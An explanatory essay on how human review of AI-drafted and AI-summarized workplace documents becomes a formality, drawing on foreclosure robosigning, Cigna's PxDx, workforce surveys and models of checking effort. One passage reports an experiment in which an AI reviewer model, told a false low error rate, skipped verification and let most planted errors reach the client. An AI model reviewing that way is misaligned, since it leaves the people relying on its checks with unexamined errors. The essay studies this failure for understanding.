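# When AI writes and AI reads: human review as a formality in workplace documents

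## What is nominal review, and how does a document pass through a workplace unread?

In most organisations, several people handle a document before anyone acts on it. One person drafts it, someone more senior checks it, and someone with authority over the budget or the policy approves it. Each of them leaves a sign-off, such as a signature, initials or a click on a button, to record that they approve the document or take responsibility for it. Outsiders tend to treat sign-offs as evidence that people examined the text.

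Office workers now have AI tools to write documents and to condense them, and can use both on the same document. A document chain is the sequence of hand-offs in which people draft a text, pass it on, condense it and act on it, with AI doing some or all of the writing and reading. A document can collect every signature it needs along this chain without anyone reading it closely. Review is nominal when the record shows it as done but it could not have changed the outcome, because the reviewer did not examine the content.

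### One supplier report, three approvals

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer buys its pressure valves from a single outside supplier. The contract is up for renewal, and company policy requires a risk report first.

An analyst has spent two weeks collecting material on a valve supplier, including a credit report, delivery records and notes from a call with its sales director. According to one line in the call notes, the supplier closed its second plant in March, so every valve now comes from one site. The analyst gives the whole folder to an AI model and asks for a supplier-risk report. Minutes later she has 22 pages, with headings, tables and a colour-coded risk matrix. Page 14 describes production at two plants, a detail the model took from last year's brochure, also in the folder. She reads the opening page, scrolls through the rest, corrects the supplier's address and submits the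 report under her own name.

Her manager has six such reports to clear that afternoon, so he asks his own AI tool for a one-page version. Under "continuity of supply" it reads "low risk, production at two sites", which matches what he remembers of the supplier. He marks the report as reviewed and sends his page upwards with the 22 pages attached.

The executive who holds the budget opens neither. Her assistant tool summarizes whatever is waiting for approval, and she renews for three years after seeing three lines: the risk is low, the price is up 3 per cent, and the analyst and manager recommend renewal.

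The approval system now holds three names and three time stamps. The wrong plant count is now an escaped error, meaning one that passes every review step and reaches the person who acts on the document. Nobody lied, and each of the three had a decent reason to trust the others. The analyst knew that two senior people would look at the report after her, the manager assumed that the analyst had read what she submitted, and the executive saw two names above her own.

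### A test for review

These cases can be sorted by asking whether the review step would have changed what happened if the document had been wrong. The manager's step would not have, because he compared a summary with his memory, and neither included the plant closure. The executive's would not have either, because the three lines she read gave her no reason for doubt. Only the analyst had heard about the closure, and she could have corrected her own report. She would probably have stopped at page 14 if she had read it, but she didn't. Review is substantive when the reviewer examines the content, has the time, knowledge and authority to change it, and would change it if it were wrong. If any of these conditions is missing, the step can become nominal.

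Whether a review is nominal does not depend on whether the document is correct. If the supplier had kept both plants, the report would have been right, but the three reviews would still have been nominal. A long run without trouble is therefore weak evidence that anyone is checking, because the drafts may simply have been mostly good.

A review can also be substantive for some kinds of error and nominal for others. If the three lines had shown a price rise of 300 per cent, the executive would surely have stopped, but her review was nominal for nearly everything else. Many real reviews are probably mixed in this way, so asking which errors a given step could catch is usually more informative than asking whether the step is genuine.

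People often conflate approving, reading and understanding a document. Approving is an act on the record, reading means going through the text, and understanding means being able to explain the text and work out what follows if part of it changes. A sign-off does not prove that a document's owner can explain or defend it. The executive approved without reading, while the analyst understood the supplier fairly well but had not read the report about it. In *Avoiding the Dead Workplace*, the blogger danmaps (2026) imagines an analyst who cannot answer ordinary questions in a meeting about the approach and assumptions behind a deliverable they own, because an AI system did the work from end to end. On danmaps's account, a healthy workflow produces both the document and an owner who can explain and defend it.

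Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it, partly explains what happened to the manager. The page in front of him was orderly and plausible, so he left the attachment closed. But automation bias does not explain every nominal review. The executive might have trusted three lines from a human assistant just as readily, and a reviewer with one hour for six reports may sign them even if he thoroughly distrusts the machine.

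Accountability, a separate matter, means having to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Tate and Yang (2026), in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, point out that the law treats generative AI tools as property, which cannot owe duties to anyone, so final accountability falls on people. Usually the organisation that uses the tool is accountable, but sometimes it is the vendor or whoever supplied bad data. Organisations therefore want a human in the loop for legal and reputational reasons. This is a person who must approve or can correct what an AI system produces before it takes effect, and the valve company has three. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, calls the phrase a catch-all that provides reassurance and lets the technical discussion carry on.

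### Unread sign-off before AI

Nominal review can happen without a language model. Around 2010, it came out that large American mortgage companies had been signing sworn court documents in bulk. In 23 states and jurisdictions, a lender must go through a court to take a home after missed payments. The lender often files an affidavit, a sworn statement in which the signer claims personal knowledge of the debt. Judges routinely decided these cases from the documents, without a trial, so they relied heavily on the affidavit being true.

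Jeffrey Stephan led the team that handled these papers at GMAC Mortgage, later Ally Financial. He testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month, a figure that the inspector general of the US housing department (HUD) repeated in *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). In the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2010), which a homeowner's lawyer took for a foreclosure case in Maine, he agreed that judges relied on the affidavits. He also agreed that he did not read every paragraph, inspect the exhibits, or know whether anything beyond the balances and the due date was true.

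Stephan insisted that he checked the figures every time against the company's computer system, and that each affidavit took him five to ten minutes. Even at five minutes each, 400 affidavits a day would have taken more than 33 hours. The ABA Journal estimated that he had a minute and a half per document, and the inspector general concluded that he routinely signed without verifying the information. Even if he did check the figures every time, his review could have caught no substantive error except a wrong balance. It would have missed a false statement that the lender owned the loan.

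Other signers described much the same routine in depositions that the news organisation ProPublica collected. Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase had no personal knowledge of what she signed, but she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge." Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank spent no more than 30 seconds on a document and relied on an outside contractor to vet the contents. Stephan relied on the outside lawyers who prepared the affidavits, and his own staff added little more than his name. Each signer relied on someone else to check the document, much as the analyst, the manager and the executive did.

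*A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (HUD Office of Inspector General, 2012) defines "robosigning" as signing documents automatically "without performing a due diligence review or verification of the facts". Investigators found it at all five of the largest companies that serviced federally insured mortgages. Most of the signers at Wells Fargo checked only that their own names were typed correctly. Wells Fargo and Chase gave some employees titles such as vice president solely so they could sign. In February 2012 the five companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the Justice Department and 49 state attorneys general.

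The banks maintained throughout that they had wrongly evicted nobody. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the signers would have caught an error. The inspector general found debts at Bank of America and Chase that were unsupported or mathematically wrong, and a signer who checks only the spelling of her name would not notice either problem.

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used software to judge claims but still had doctors sign the rejections. Insurance rules in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna built a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which compares each treatment with a list of conditions Cigna accepts for it and flags mismatches. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023, from internal records and interviews with former staff, that company doctors then signed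 the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months of 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

One of those rejected was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The doctor named on his rejection letter had turned down roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. On appeal, a different Cigna doctor upheld the rejection, saying the records showed no earlier deficiency. Cigna paid only after an outside doctor went through the medical record and reversed the decision. One case cannot establish an error rate, but this one shows that reading the file could change the outcome, since the file had contained the reason to pay all along.

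*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes substantive review by Debby Day, who read the files that nurses had prepared and kept finding the wrong name, body part or disease. In a request for an epilepsy evaluation of a newborn, the nurse had entered the mother as the patient. Day corrected the error, which averted an almost certain denial. She says her bosses told her to work faster.

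Cigna called the 2023 reporting on PxDx "biased and incomplete", said that the system exists to speed up payment, and said it was incorrect to describe doctors as denying claims unexamined. In its answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary but denied that it is an "algorithm". By then, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California had let part of the suit proceed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide what was necessary. According to Courthouse News, Drozd would not accept that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling on whether the complaint was good enough to go forward, and no court has yet made a final finding.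 The two sides were still taking depositions when they filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August.

### What changes when AI writes and reads

Both systems depended on repetition. The affidavits were near-identical forms, and PxDx covered a fixed list of cheap tests and treatments that a Cigna team had drawn up for it. Supplier reports, policy memos and strategy papers are different each time, and until recently producing or digesting them in bulk took a good deal of thought.

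Researchers at the ADM+S Centre in Australia note that email and digitisation had already made messages easier to produce and distribute, and they expect AI to intensify this trend. In *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick (2024) predicted that every major office program would soon have a button for generating a first draft and that managers would start their reports with it. Tate and Yang now estimate that a plausible 50-page report takes 15 to 30 minutes to generate and hours to check.

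AI has also made it easier to skip reading. Focused Chaos' *How I Use AI Without Outsourcing the Thinking*, a newsletter piece by a consultant who works with corporate clients, describes how someone feeds a pile of analysis to a model and gets 22 pages, which the recipient either skims or asks another AI to summarize. This is one practitioner's experience and doesn't show how often this happens.

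Executives have always worked from other people's summaries, but whoever wrote a summary used to have to read at least some of the original. The author had read it too, since a person who types out 22 pages goes through every sentence at least once. With AI, a report can be written and summarized without anyone reading it. The valve company's executive was no lazier than her predecessors, but she had no manager who had been forced to read page 14 in order to shorten it.

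For the same reason, a polished text is now weaker evidence of careful work. A long, well-organised report used to suggest that somebody had spent days on the subject, though it was never proof, since people can write fluent nonsense without AI. The effort also helped writers think. As the Focused Chaos writer puts it, "the cost of writing forced you to decide what mattered." Researchers at the Berlin institute HIIG add that people sometimes arrive at a thought only by writing it down. Without that effort, polish shows very little. A writer for the training provider Itec Skills nearly sent an AI-improved email that looked finished but had key dates transposed. The software company Atlassian found in its own research that entry-level staff became much worse at spotting flaws once AI had polished a draft, while managers did about as well as before, so experience seems to offer some protection.

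Labels on AI output identify the tool, but they do not restore the lost evidence that a person did the thinking. The Focused Chaos writer observes that a watermark is the same for a 3,000-word report generated from one line of instruction as for a paragraph that a person wrote and asked the model to tighten.

Volume exposed the older cases. A lawyer in Maine kept coming across the same GMAC signature, and reporters obtained a Cigna spreadsheet with each doctor's count. But the analyst, the manager and the executive each sign an ordinary number of documents at an ordinary pace, and a report that someone studied for two hours looks the same in the approval log as one that nobody opened.

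## How common is it to pass on or act on AI text without reading it?

Approval logs do not show who read what, so most of the evidence comes from surveys in which people describe their own habits. Roughly three or four in ten AI users say they at least sometimes rely on AI text, or send it out, without fully checking it. Between 40 and 54 per cent of company directors who use AI for board work have it summarize their papers, but the published results do not show how many also read the originals. None of the surveys can show what share of documents no one reads at any stage.

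### Surveys by researchers and accounting firms

Directors are a good test of how often people use AI to read for them, because they receive a packet of reports (the board papers, or board book) before each meeting and then vote on what is in it. For *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, Lang, Lien and Timmermans (2026) surveyed Norwegian board members in January and February 2026 and got 777 usable responses. Nearly three-quarters had at least tried AI in their board work. Of those users, 43 per cent named drafting communications, the most common use, and 40 per cent named pre-reading and summarizing board materials, which is just under three in ten of all respondents.

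Even this is probably too high for Norwegian boards as a whole. The survey invitation reached about 70,000 people through board associations, LinkedIn groups and customers of the software company Orgbrain, and roughly one in ninety gave a usable response. More than half of the respondents use AI every day. Lang and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on adoption. The survey is also not fully independent, because Orgbrain co-produced it and sells board software that drafts minutes with AI. Kragh (2026), in *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms*, names the accounting firm KPMG as another partner.

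"Pre-reading" could also mean two things. One director may ask for a summary to help her navigate a thick packet and then read the packet, which is good preparation, while another may read only the summary. Only 13 per cent of respondents were comfortable with AI as a decision-maker, and Lang and colleagues conclude that board members are unwilling to delegate judgment to it. That conclusion doesn't follow for anyone who reads only the summary, as the valve company's executive did.

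For *Board use of AI* (2026), Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance, a US membership body, surveyed people who run boards' paperwork, mainly corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers. The survey covered 92 public and 14 private companies in March and April 2026. Deloitte and the Society asked whether, to the respondents' knowledge, directors had used AI for meeting-related work in the past six months. Of the 73 people who answered for public companies, 71 per cent did not know. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how many directors use AI to summarize their papers, but it suggests that a company may not know whether its directors do. Some respondents also commented that management was using AI to prepare the board's materials, so AI may also be helping to write the papers.

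In the largest survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 66 per cent of employees who use AI said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating the information. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues questioned nationally representative samples totalling 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). More than 32,000 of the respondents were workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

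That 66 per cent includes everyone who did not answer "never" when asked "how often". Of all respondents, 24 per cent said "rarely" and 42 per cent said "sometimes", "often" or "very often". The 42 per cent is a better measure of habit, because the 66 per cent also counts someone who once accepted a suggested synonym without thinking. Both figures are shares of respondents, not of documents. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report careless or inappropriate use (63 against 46 per cent), but also more likely to say they examine AI output critically most of the time (53 against 40 per cent). Many people evidently check some outputs and accept others unchecked.

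### Surveys by software vendors

Companies that sell AI or document software have asked more direct questions. Each also sells something to address the problem it describes, which is a reason to look closely at how it counts.

OnBoard sells software for running board meetings, including an AI tool that summarizes board papers. Its *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) drew 531 responses from people who sit on boards or work for them, and closed on 1 June 2026. Of the directors, 92 per cent had used AI for board work in the previous six months, and 54 per cent of those users had it summarize board books, reports or other documents. That is about half of all the directors surveyed, well above the Norwegian figure. The difference could come from the country, the later date or who chose to respond.

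OnBoard is mainly worried about leaks, because directors upload confidential papers to consumer chatbots. Company rules also focus mainly on security. In Deloitte's survey, 28 per cent of public companies had guidance for directors on keeping board materials secure when they use AI, but only 8 per cent expected anyone to review the output or check its accuracy. AI policies don't seem to discourage AI summaries. Among OnBoard's respondents, 80 per cent of those on boards that enforce a policy with signatures and regular reviews use AI to summarize board books, compared with 50 per cent on boards with no policy. Only 32 respondents came from boards with an enforced policy, and those boards tend to be larger, so the policy may not explain the difference.

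OnBoard is also careless with at least one number. It first gives 60 per cent as the share of directors whose boards have no formal AI policy, and later as the share of boards with no record of which AI tools their directors use.

*The AI Edit Effect* (Turquay, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,000 full-time US professionals by Smallpdf, which sells tools for editing and signing PDF files. About two-thirds regularly use AI for work documents, and 29 per cent of those users do not fully review AI-written documents before sending them. One in five had sent an AI-written document that later turned out to contain an error. On average, respondents produced 4.5 AI-assisted documents a week and spent 33 minutes a week correcting AI output, or about seven minutes per document. This figure excludes time spent reading without changing anything. Seven minutes would be very little for a 22-page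 report, but many of these documents may be a page long.

Glean sells AI software that searches and uses a company's internal information. In a press release of 10 June, *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), it announced that 69 per cent of AI users admit to "botshitting", which means shipping AI-generated work they have not verified, do not fully understand or cannot stand behind. The figure comes from *The Work AI Index 2026*, for which Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 people between December 2025 and January 2026. All were full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer.

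The 69 per cent, however, also counts people who used a tool their employer had not approved, or who blamed AI for their own mistake. Someone could do either after reading every word. The narrower answers are more useful here:

- 41 per cent sometimes deliver AI-generated work they could not explain if asked.
- 39 per cent sometimes deliver AI-assisted work they do not fully check.
- 12 per cent knowingly ship AI output they believe is wrong.

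These rates vary with the job and the amount of AI use. In professional services such as law, accounting and consulting, 28 per cent sometimes deliver work they don't fully check, while in construction 42 per cent do. Among people who use AI for less than a fifth of their working time, 24 per cent deliver work they could not explain. The share rises to 54 per cent among those who use it for at least half.

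Hinds and colleagues also have evidence that many workers check AI output. In the month before the survey, 77 per cent of workers had corrected or redone AI-assisted work, and they reported spending an average of 2.2 hours a week supervising AI output. Workers whose AI tools could not reach the company information they needed were about twice as likely to ship work they could not explain as those whose tools could (54 against 26 per cent). This comparison deserves more suspicion because Glean's product is meant to supply that access.

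Vendors gain if the problem looks large, yet their figures for unchecked work (29 and 39 per cent) are lower than the 42 per cent from Gillespie and colleagues. Sales motives alone probably don't explain the results. But Smallpdf and Glean asked about work that people send to others, which they may well check more carefully, while Gillespie and colleagues asked about relying on AI output at all.

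Readers often don't know that AI wrote a draft. In Smallpdf's survey, 31 per cent of regular users had presented AI-generated work as entirely their own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*, reports a similar figure of 32.5 per cent, down from 48.7 per cent a year earlier. It comes from a survey of 2,037 working US adults for WalkMe, which sells software that guides employees through other programs. People may be disclosing AI use more, or they may be so used to AI drafting that they no longer think of it as passing something off.

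### What the answers leave out

People tend to under-report behaviour that makes them look lazy. Gillespie and colleagues kept their survey anonymous for this reason, but still warn that it may understate careless use. Surveys can also overstate it, because asking whether someone has ever skipped a check captures trivial cases as well as serious ones.

The wording of a survey question also affects the results. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 72 per cent said they had at some point put less effort into their work because they could rely on AI. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) describes a newer Gallup survey in which frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in mental effort. These results can both be true, because a person may put less effort into one report and still work as hard as ever over the whole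 week.

The word "review" is the hardest to interpret. Turquay uses three different standards to describe the people who fall short in Smallpdf's survey: they don't "fully" review, don't read "carefully" or, in finance and technology, don't read "word-for-word". An expert who goes straight to the four figures that matter and checks them against the source has not read word for word, but she may have reviewed the document substantively. Someone who reads every sentence without knowing the subject would meet all three standards and could still miss the wrong plant count. The valve company's manager could honestly have told a pollster that he reviews his reports.

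### AI at both ends

Separate figures for writers and readers who use AI do not show how often AI both writes and reads the same document. General figures on AI use set loose limits on how common this is. According to Kemp, 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16 per cent used it daily. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, gives 28 per cent for use at least weekly, from a study by Gallup and two partner organisations.

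If a share *p* of employees use AI, and the writers and readers of documents are each representative of all employees, then the share of documents whose writer and reader both use AI is at most *p* and at least 2*p* − 1, or zero if that is negative. If writers and readers pair up at random, the share is *p* × *p*.

| How often they use AI | Share of US employees | Both ends, lowest possible | Both ends, random pairing | Both ends, highest possible |
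| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least a few times a year | 53% | 6% | 28% | 53% |
| At least weekly | 28% | 0% | 8% | 28% |
| Daily | 16% | 0% | 3% | 16% |

These limits are probably too low for offices, because people with desk jobs write most of the documents and use more AI than cooks or drivers do. In the survey by Hinds and colleagues, 87 per cent of computer-based workers used AI at work. At that rate, at least 74 per cent of documents would pass between two AI users. But a person who uses AI every day may still write her own reports and read the ones she receives. The share of documents that AI both drafts and condenses must therefore be smaller than the share that passes between two AI users, and the share that nobody reads must be smaller still.

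Better figures on how often senders and approvers each skip reading would not show how often both skip the same document. If a company's staff send out 30 per cent of reports unread and its managers approve 40 per cent after reading only a summary, the share that neither sender nor approver reads in full could be anything from zero to 30 per cent. It would be 12 per cent if the two habits were unrelated, but they probably aren't. Senders and approvers are both tempted to skip long routine reports, which raises the share. A manager who has caught an analyst sending unread drafts may read her next one line by line, which lowers it.

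These surveys didn't measure the overlap, because each respondent described only their own part of the process. To measure it, researchers would have to follow the same documents from draft to decision. There is firmer evidence for some narrower tasks, such as logs of what clinicians do with AI drafts and estimates of how many peer reviews AI wrote, but these also cover only one step at a time.

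## Why do people check less as AI output grows?

Surveys can measure how many people skip checks, but they rarely show why. Some reviewers are surely lazy, but even a conscientious person has reasons to check less. Checking takes time, it finds fewer errors as AI drafts improve, and the reviewer often doesn't bear the consequences of the errors that get through.

### When a check is worth the time

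*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search problem, using mathematics that Bernard Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s. Suppose an AI draft contains an error with probability *q*. If there is an error, a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it and *R* minutes to fix it. A missed error takes *c* minutes of someone's time later. The reviewer wants to minimize the expected total time.

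In Lijo's main example, κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to sort out. If one draft in ten contains an error, a reviewer has about a 2 per cent chance of finding one in the first minute of checking (10 per cent divided by 5). Finding it saves 590 minutes, so the first minute of checking saves almost 12 minutes on average. Later minutes save less, because a reviewer who has found nothing so far has more reason to think the draft is sound. The chance that an error is present and still unfound after *V* minutes is *q* × e^(−*V*/κ), and the reviewer should stop once another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average.

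Two formulas follow:

- Checking pays only if the error rate is above *q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*).
- Above that threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(*q* / *q*†).

With Lijo's figures, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85 per cent. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the reviewer should check for about 12 minutes, which leaves an error in 0.85 per cent of drafts.

If the AI improves until only one draft in a hundred contains an error, the best checking time falls to about 50 seconds, but 0.85 per cent of drafts still go out with an error. In this model, a reviewer who knows the error rate always stops checking at the same level of remaining risk, so a better AI makes the work faster without reducing the share of errors that get through. That share falls only when the AI's own error rate drops below that level, and the reviewer then doesn't check at all.

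Some of the decline in checking may be what a careful person should do. Each tenfold fall in the error rate cuts checking time by 11.5 minutes, as long as the rate is still high enough, given the stakes, to justify checking. Going from 90 to 99 per cent accuracy therefore saves as much time as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent.

### Trusting the AI too much

The calculation uses the reviewer's estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. A reviewer who thinks the rate is 1 per cent when it is really 10 will check for those 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes. About 8.5 per cent of drafts then go out with an error, ten times as many as before.

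This reviewer looks efficient because her time sheet shows about 12 minutes saved on every draft, but the total time spent, including the time someone else spends fixing errors, rises by 33.5 minutes. Trusting the AI ten times too little wastes much less time, about 7 minutes per draft. Lijo concludes that anyone who must misjudge an AI should trust it too little rather than too much.

Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on AI reviewers because an experimenter can tell them an error rate and count exactly how much they check. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs, each with nine financial figures from company filings, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the briefs and could look up any figure in the filings. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as 3 minutes of lost time and each missed error as ten hours. Looking up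 all nine figures therefore saved time on average if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contained an error.

In the main comparison, 12 of 40 drafts (30 per cent) contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it caught all 12. When he told it the rate was 3 per cent, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 9 of the 12 wrong figures reached the client. Based on the time values in its instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of damage.

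The reviewer went wrong by not checking. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Lijo also tried warning it to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified, but in 26 of 40 reviews it called the 3 per cent figure unverified and still checked nothing.

Lijo is clear that the experiment did not directly test how people behave. It covered one model, which was given the costs in writing and mostly did the arithmetic. Even so, the model did not quite follow the formula, in which checking time rises gradually with the error rate. When it was told the true error rate, over a range of rates, it nearly always checked either every figure or none, switching between 2 and 10 per cent. An office worker isn't given the costs and usually doesn't know the error rate, so she has to base her trust on something else, such as how the text reads or how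 the last twenty drafts turned out.

### When someone else pays for the error

The 600 minutes in Lijo's example are all the time lost to an escaped error, whoever loses it. The reviewer may lose only a small part of that. Suppose a manager approves a flawed report, another department spends ten hours repairing the damage, and the manager loses 20 minutes to an awkward meeting. If he weighs only his own time, his threshold is 5 / (20 − 10), or 50 per cent, so he has no reason to check unless at least half of all drafts are wrong.

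At an error rate of 10 per cent, he loses an expected 2 minutes per draft by skipping the check and 12 minutes by doing it. His employer loses an expected 60 minutes per draft if he skips the check, compared with about 18 if he checks properly. Even if he knows the true error rate, he saves himself time by signing drafts unread.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about programmers who skim AI-proposed code changes. When the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review becomes rational "even for someone who intends to be careful." The consequences can be remote within the organisation, as with the manager, or in time. The valve company's executive renewed a contract for three years, and she may have changed jobs before the second plant matters.

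An employer could try to fix this by making reviewers bear more of the consequences of missed errors, but the stakes needed to motivate checking rise as the AI improves. When 10 per cent of drafts contain an error, the manager must have at least 60 minutes at stake for checking to be worthwhile. At 1 per cent he needs 510 minutes at stake, because he checks a hundred drafts for each error he finds. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School analyse the same problem in terms of pay. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports their finding that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, since reviewers spend their effort on output that is almost always correct.

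### Relying on the other reviewers

A company that worries about careless review may add another reviewer. If three people each independently catch half of all errors, 12.5 per cent of errors get past all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). But if two sign because they trust the third, 50 per cent get through. If all three rely on one another, as the analyst, the manager and the executive did, every error gets through.

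Lijo's model has only one reviewer, but it is easy to add a second. Suppose the analyst checks for 12 minutes and brings the error rate down to 0.85 per cent. That is the threshold, so a manager with the same costs who knows what she did should not check at all. His trust is reasonable if she did check, but if she didn't, he is approving drafts with a 10 per cent error rate while believing it is 0.85 per cent.

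People can also rely on those who review a document after them. The analyst may expect her manager and the executive each to catch half of the errors that reach them, so that only a quarter of those she misses would do any damage. The expected time lost to an error she misses then falls from 600 minutes to 150, ignoring the time the others spend fixing it, and she checks for about 5 minutes. If neither of the others checks, 3.6 per cent of drafts go out with an error.

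The table compares these reviewers. In every row, 10 per cent of drafts contain an error, each error the reviewer misses actually takes up 600 minutes of the organisation's time, and nobody else catches any errors.

| Reviewer | Checking time per draft | Drafts that go out with an error | Total cost to the organisation per draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the error rate and counts the full cost | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 18 min |
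| Expects two later reviewers to catch half each | 5.1 min | 3.6% | 27 min |
| Thinks the error rate is 1 per cent | 0.8 min | 8.5% | 52 min |
| Feels only 20 minutes of the damage | 0 min | 10% | 60 min |

Psychologists have studied this kind of reliance in the laboratory as social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, gave people a routine error-checking task and varied their position in a chain of checkers. The second checker spent less time on the document and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first checker was less reliable.

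Later results are more mixed. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for a hidden letter. Those who could not see their partner's marks worked as hard as people searching alone. In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks from an apparently excellent first inspector. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent 8.9 and people working alone spent 7.6, but the difference between second inspectors and people working alone was not statistically significant. Pairs still did much better than individuals in the last part of that experiment, when the marks stopped appearing, finding 67 per cent of the targets compared with 36 per cent.

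A second reviewer is therefore often worth having, at least when both people look at the same material. A second reviewer helps less in office approval chains. The valve company's manager and executive both knew that someone had already approved the report, and both read only a summary, so their errors could not have been independent, however good their intentions.

People may also check less carefully when a machine has checked first. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had students look for defects on images of circuit boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected. The robot marked every defect for three rounds and then missed five. Students working after it found 3.3 of the five on average, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups moved the viewing window over almost the whole board, and both reported high effort. The students who followed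 the robot seem to have paid less attention to what they were viewing, which neither a time log nor a survey would show.

### More documents than anyone can read

So far we have assumed that reviewers have as much time as they want. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, assumes instead that their time is limited. If *V* is the number of documents that need review in a given period, *L* the time it takes to review one properly, and *C* the reviewers' available time, then substantive review is possible only if *V* × *L* ≤ *C*. When the load persistently exceeds that limit, reviewers must skip some documents or review each one less thoroughly. Naito argues that review then becomes nominal, even though reviewers keep approving documents at the usual rate.

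Lijo's figures show how fast this can happen. A reviewer who spends 12.3 minutes on each draft can check 39 in an eight-hour day, not counting time for repairs. If AI doubles the number of drafts to 78 and she divides the day evenly, each gets about 6 minutes, and the share sent out with an error rises from 0.85 to 2.9 per cent. Although she is just as diligent as before, the errors she lets through rise from about one every three days to more than two a day, partly because there are twice as many drafts.

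Some evidence suggests that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time for each document. Naito cites research by Frakes and Wasserman on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers would help, but Naito argues that it cannot keep up for long. If the load grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity grows by a constant amount, the load must eventually exceed capacity. With the load growing at 30 per cent a year, doubling an otherwise fixed capacity delays that point by only 2.6 years. Slowing the load's growth helps more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time before that happens. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review.

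The inequality is mathematically sound, but its inputs are guesses. Naito calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis and says there is better evidence that volume is growing than that each document takes longer to review. The argument, first made in Naito's *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), also covers places where anyone may submit documents, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals. Japan's patent office, which could not simply ask for fewer applications, received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

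An employer can limit the load on its managers because it decides how many supplier reports it wants and how long they should be. The load is still likely to grow because the people who write reports don't spend the time needed to review them. The valve company's analyst spent minutes producing 22 pages that would have taken her manager perhaps an hour to review, and she didn't have to account for that hour. Unless someone above them limits the number or length of reports, each analyst has good reason to send a full report and none to shorten it.

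### Why rare errors are easier to miss

As AI improves, reviewers meet fewer errors, and people are worse at spotting things they seldom see. In a 2005 visual search study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a larger gap in a game where players had to spot illegal items. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

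These people still seem able to tell a target from its background. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable change in that ability. But after a long run of images with nothing in them, people want much more evidence before they report a target, so they dismiss more of the doubtful cases. A manager who has approved forty sound reports may likewise see an odd plant count and assume he has misremembered.

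The effect may be smaller in an office. Caruso and colleagues found that it is larger when participants learn after every image whether they were right, and office reviewers seldom get feedback that quickly. They also found signs that small studies overestimate the effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, showed that many of the misses disappear when people can take back a hasty answer, as a reader can by turning back a page. All of these experiments also used images, while finding a wrong plant count in a report depends on knowing something about the supplier as well as on looking carefully.

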